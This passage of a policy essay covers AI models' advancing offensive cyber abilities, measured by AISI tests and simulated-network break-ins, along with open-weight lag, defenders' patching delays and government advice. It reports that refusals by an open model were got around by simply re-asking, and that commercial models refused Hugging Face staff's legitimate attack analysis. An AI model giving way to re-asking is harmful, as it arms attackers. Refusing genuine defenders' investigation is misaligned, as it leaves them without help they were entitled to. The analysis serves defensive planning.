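In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of almost six a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Data on general software tasks from METR, a research group that measures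 AI abilities, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Only six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, so AISI can no longer tell how much longer a task these models could handle. Experts timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. AISI also limits how much computation a model may use, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do.

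Simulated company networks are a harder test. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

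The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The last difference matters less once similar models are available without safeguards.

### How long until anyone can download it?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on their own computers, so they can watch for misuse and ban users. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and its maker can't take it back. Defenders therefore have from the release of a closed model until the release of an equally capable open one to prepare.

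AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June, with closed models from the previous November and February. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model that didn't get as far. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but asking again a few times got around this.

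In July, it was unclear whether open models would soon match the spring's jump in capability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well below the newest closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

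AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became downloadable in November, did about as well on three new test networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The gap between the releases was about five months, within the range AISI had measured in July. The chosen defenders had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of a downloadable model of roughly that class.

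Attackers' actual lag can be shorter or longer than this gap. Some criminals already misuse commercial models, as in the Amazon firewall case, so they don't need to wait for an open one. Many others keep using old exploits for as long as they work.

### How long do defenders need?

Defenders vary far more than attackers in how quickly they adjust to new technology. The companies in Project Glasswing were publishing many more flaws within two months of getting Mythos Preview. Ordinary organizations adjust much more slowly. For example, the wave of break-ins through remote-access tools that followed the rush to remote work took about four years to subside. Equipment that can't be patched keeps its flaws until its owners replace it.

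The table combines these lags with a six-month lag for attackers, which is about the same as the open-model gap. The numbers are rough, and the equipment's ten-year life is an assumption.

| Who has to adjust | Defenders' lag | Attackers' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A software maker with early access to the best models | About 3 months | None, since the maker is 3 months ahead |
| An ordinary company | About 4 years | About 3.5 years |
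| The owner of equipment that nobody updates | 10 years | About 9.5 years |

A single figure for how long attackers would have the advantage would therefore be misleading. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has forecast a similar split between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable.

These estimates cover one jump in ability, but new models arrive every few months. If a new generation came every six months, the lag formula would put the ordinary company seven generations behind on average. That is probably too pessimistic, because much of the adjustment doesn't have to be repeated. A company that has learned to install patches in two days is better protected against every later model. The lag should shrink sharply after the first adjustment, which is a reason to make that adjustment early.

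### Helping defenders adjust sooner

Automatic updates have the best evidence for shortening the attackers' advantage. Programs that update themselves and office computers with automatic patching tools get patched far sooner than network equipment. Some of that difference arises because restarting network equipment disrupts everyone on the network, rather than just one person as with a laptop.

Carlini and colleagues therefore also recommend fixes that need no restart, and urge software makers to release more of them outside the regular schedule. They give no measurements of how well this works, but it would plausibly help, because such fixes would not have to wait for a maintenance window.

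AI-written fixes would help most where there are too few people to write and check them, as among the volunteers who received Anthropic's reports. A model can draft a patch, reproduce the problem and spot duplicate reports, but the maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the result. Schneier suggests that AI could test a patch on a generated copy of the customer's system, which would remove one reason customers delay installing it. He also imagines networks that find and repair flaws by themselves, including flaws in other companies' products. Software licenses would have to change first, and someone would have to accept liability when a patch that didn't come from the vendor broke something.

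Organizations that install patches bear most of the risk of faster patching, because they suffer the outage if a patch is faulty. Automatic updating also lets one supplier's mistake reach many customers at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Small organizations need training as well as tools. Aspen Digital wants CISA to give operators of critical infrastructure a catalog of AI models along with training and worked examples, because staff who can't judge a model's findings can't use them. Taxpayers would pay for this, but it would probably be good value, since a neglected hospital or water company is unlikely to do it alone.

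### Keeping the best tools from attackers for longer

Project Glasswing shows that a staged release can help software makers, who disclosed far more flaws with no visible rise in attacks. But competitors limit how long a developer's head start can last. Open models are 4 to 7 months behind, so during the second half of a year-long staged release, attackers could download a model with similar capabilities to the one still being withheld from defenders.

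The makers of open models can also lengthen the lag. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three test networks. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the cut weakened the model's hacking without a version trained on all the data to compare it with. But the result does show that an open model with reduced hacking data can still be about as good at hacking as a leading closed model from a few months earlier.

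The defenders left out are harmed most. Madhavapeddy had to ask for access to protect OCaml. In July, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, commercial models refused to help its staff analyze the attack because the requests looked like hacking. According to Aspen Digital, the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. Safeguards that can't distinguish investigators from intruders also delay defenders. Verifying defenders and giving them fewer restrictions would reduce that delay, but verification takes time and favors large, well-known organizations.

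Staged release does little to help the people who install patches. Seven months is long enough for a company like Microsoft to search its code for flaws, but in Qualys's data 13 percent of cases were still unfixed six months after CISA listed the flaw.

### Slowing the change

If new generations of AI came half as often and both sides still took as long to learn each one, attackers' average lead would halve. In theory, slowing progress is therefore the most direct remedy for an advantage that comes from the pace of change. There has been no general slowdown to learn from, only delays to particular models.

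The American measures of 2026 give defenders little time compared with the lags. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. At AISI's rate of doubling every 4.7 months, the length of task a model can handle grows by about 16 percent in 30 days. Thirty days is long enough to test a model and warn the makers of software it can break into, but not long enough for most organizations to change how they work.

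On June 12 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models after someone reported a way around their safeguards, and it lifted the restriction on June 30. Anthropic then tested the same method on weaker commercial models, which Aspen Digital interprets as an indirect challenge to the reason for the restriction. Members of Congress have since proposed two bills that would let officials restrict or shut down a model that could cause a catastrophe. Those powers are meant for emergencies and would not change the general pace of technological change.

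A slowdown that covered only some developers could backfire. If the leading American companies paused for six months while the makers of open models continued at the same pace, the gap of 4 to 7 months between them would nearly vanish, and defenders would lose their early access to stronger tools. A slowdown would also keep attackers and defenders at their present level of ability for longer, which is harmful if they are in the middle of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. It would hurt AI companies and delay benefits unrelated to security, so it is hard to justify by computer security alone. It would make more sense as part of a wider agreement that also served other purposes.

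### Protections that do not depend on speed

Some defenses work however quickly attackers learn. For example, a system that isn't connected to the internet can't be attacked from there. In the PaperCut campaign, the agents attacked servers they could reach, so a school that had kept its print server off the internet would have had more time to install the patch.

New Zealand's NCSC calls reducing internet exposure one of the most effective ways to cut the number of exploits aimed at an organization. It gives priority to administrators' login pages, old systems and equipment that controls physical machinery. The work starts with a list of what the organization owns and which parts face the internet, the step where Equifax failed. Reducing exposure is inconvenient for staff who can no longer reach a system from home and for the people who maintain it. It also doesn't stop an intruder who gets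 in through a phishing message.

Layered defenses are meant for that case, but Zero Energy shows the risk of relying on them alone. The network followed many recommended practices and was still compromised. Layers work by giving defenders time to notice an intruder, and nobody was monitoring this network. Suppose a security team takes an average of 24 hours to detect an active attacker. By Lohn's formula, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go undetected 17 percent of the time, and one lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, 53 percent. If the team needed only four hours on average, the faster attack would go undetected 2 percent of the time. Layers still help, then, if detection speeds up along with the attacks. A real intruder would also have to move more slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

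Few organizations are close to a four-hour response. In Mandiant's data for 2025, the median time to notice an intruder was 14 days. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and small organizations usually have to buy it from a specialist company. AI could make it cheaper. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists detection, automatic response and hardening systems in advance among the main uses of AI for defenders.

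Memory-safe languages largely eliminate memory flaws, and Android's record shows that they work in practice. Mythos Preview still found a memory flaw in a program written in one of these languages, in a section where the programmers had to switch off the protection to communicate with the hardware, but it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. Software makers bear the cost of switching languages, and users benefit slowly as old code disappears. AI may lower the cost by translating old programs, although the translations would need thorough testing.

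These measures also remain useful if the forecast that defenders will eventually have the advantage is wrong. Faster patching and staged releases help defenders act before attackers do, while removing an exposed server or a class of flaw leaves defenders with fewer weaknesses to fix in time.

### What governments advise

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. *The AI shift in cyber risk* says AI will improve defense over time but warns that it also makes attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. It says organizations should expect the change soon: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies addressed business leaders rather than technicians, and presented security as part of keeping a business running.

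That timing fits the evidence on attackers, since an open model had matched June's leading closed model by November. It fits the evidence on defenders less well, because most organizations have never adapted to anything within months. The statement is better read as a warning about when the danger will arrive than as a forecast of when defenders will be ready.

British advice became more urgent after the Zero Energy result. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, argues that AI's progress changes how all organizations should calculate risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it tells organizations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. Verizon's median time to fully fix an exploited flaw was 43 days, so few organizations can install every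 patch that quickly. Exposing fewer systems to the internet makes the target more realistic, because fewer patches are then that urgent.

A CISA directive to American federal agencies takes a similar approach. It ranks flaws by whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it could do. In July the US government also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordinating reports of flaws. Aspen Digital welcomes both but notes that the government has not explained how Gold Eagle will check patches or help organizations that can't afford to install them. New Zealand's agency goes further than the others by telling organizations to assume that attackers will get in, and to prepare to detect them and recover their data.
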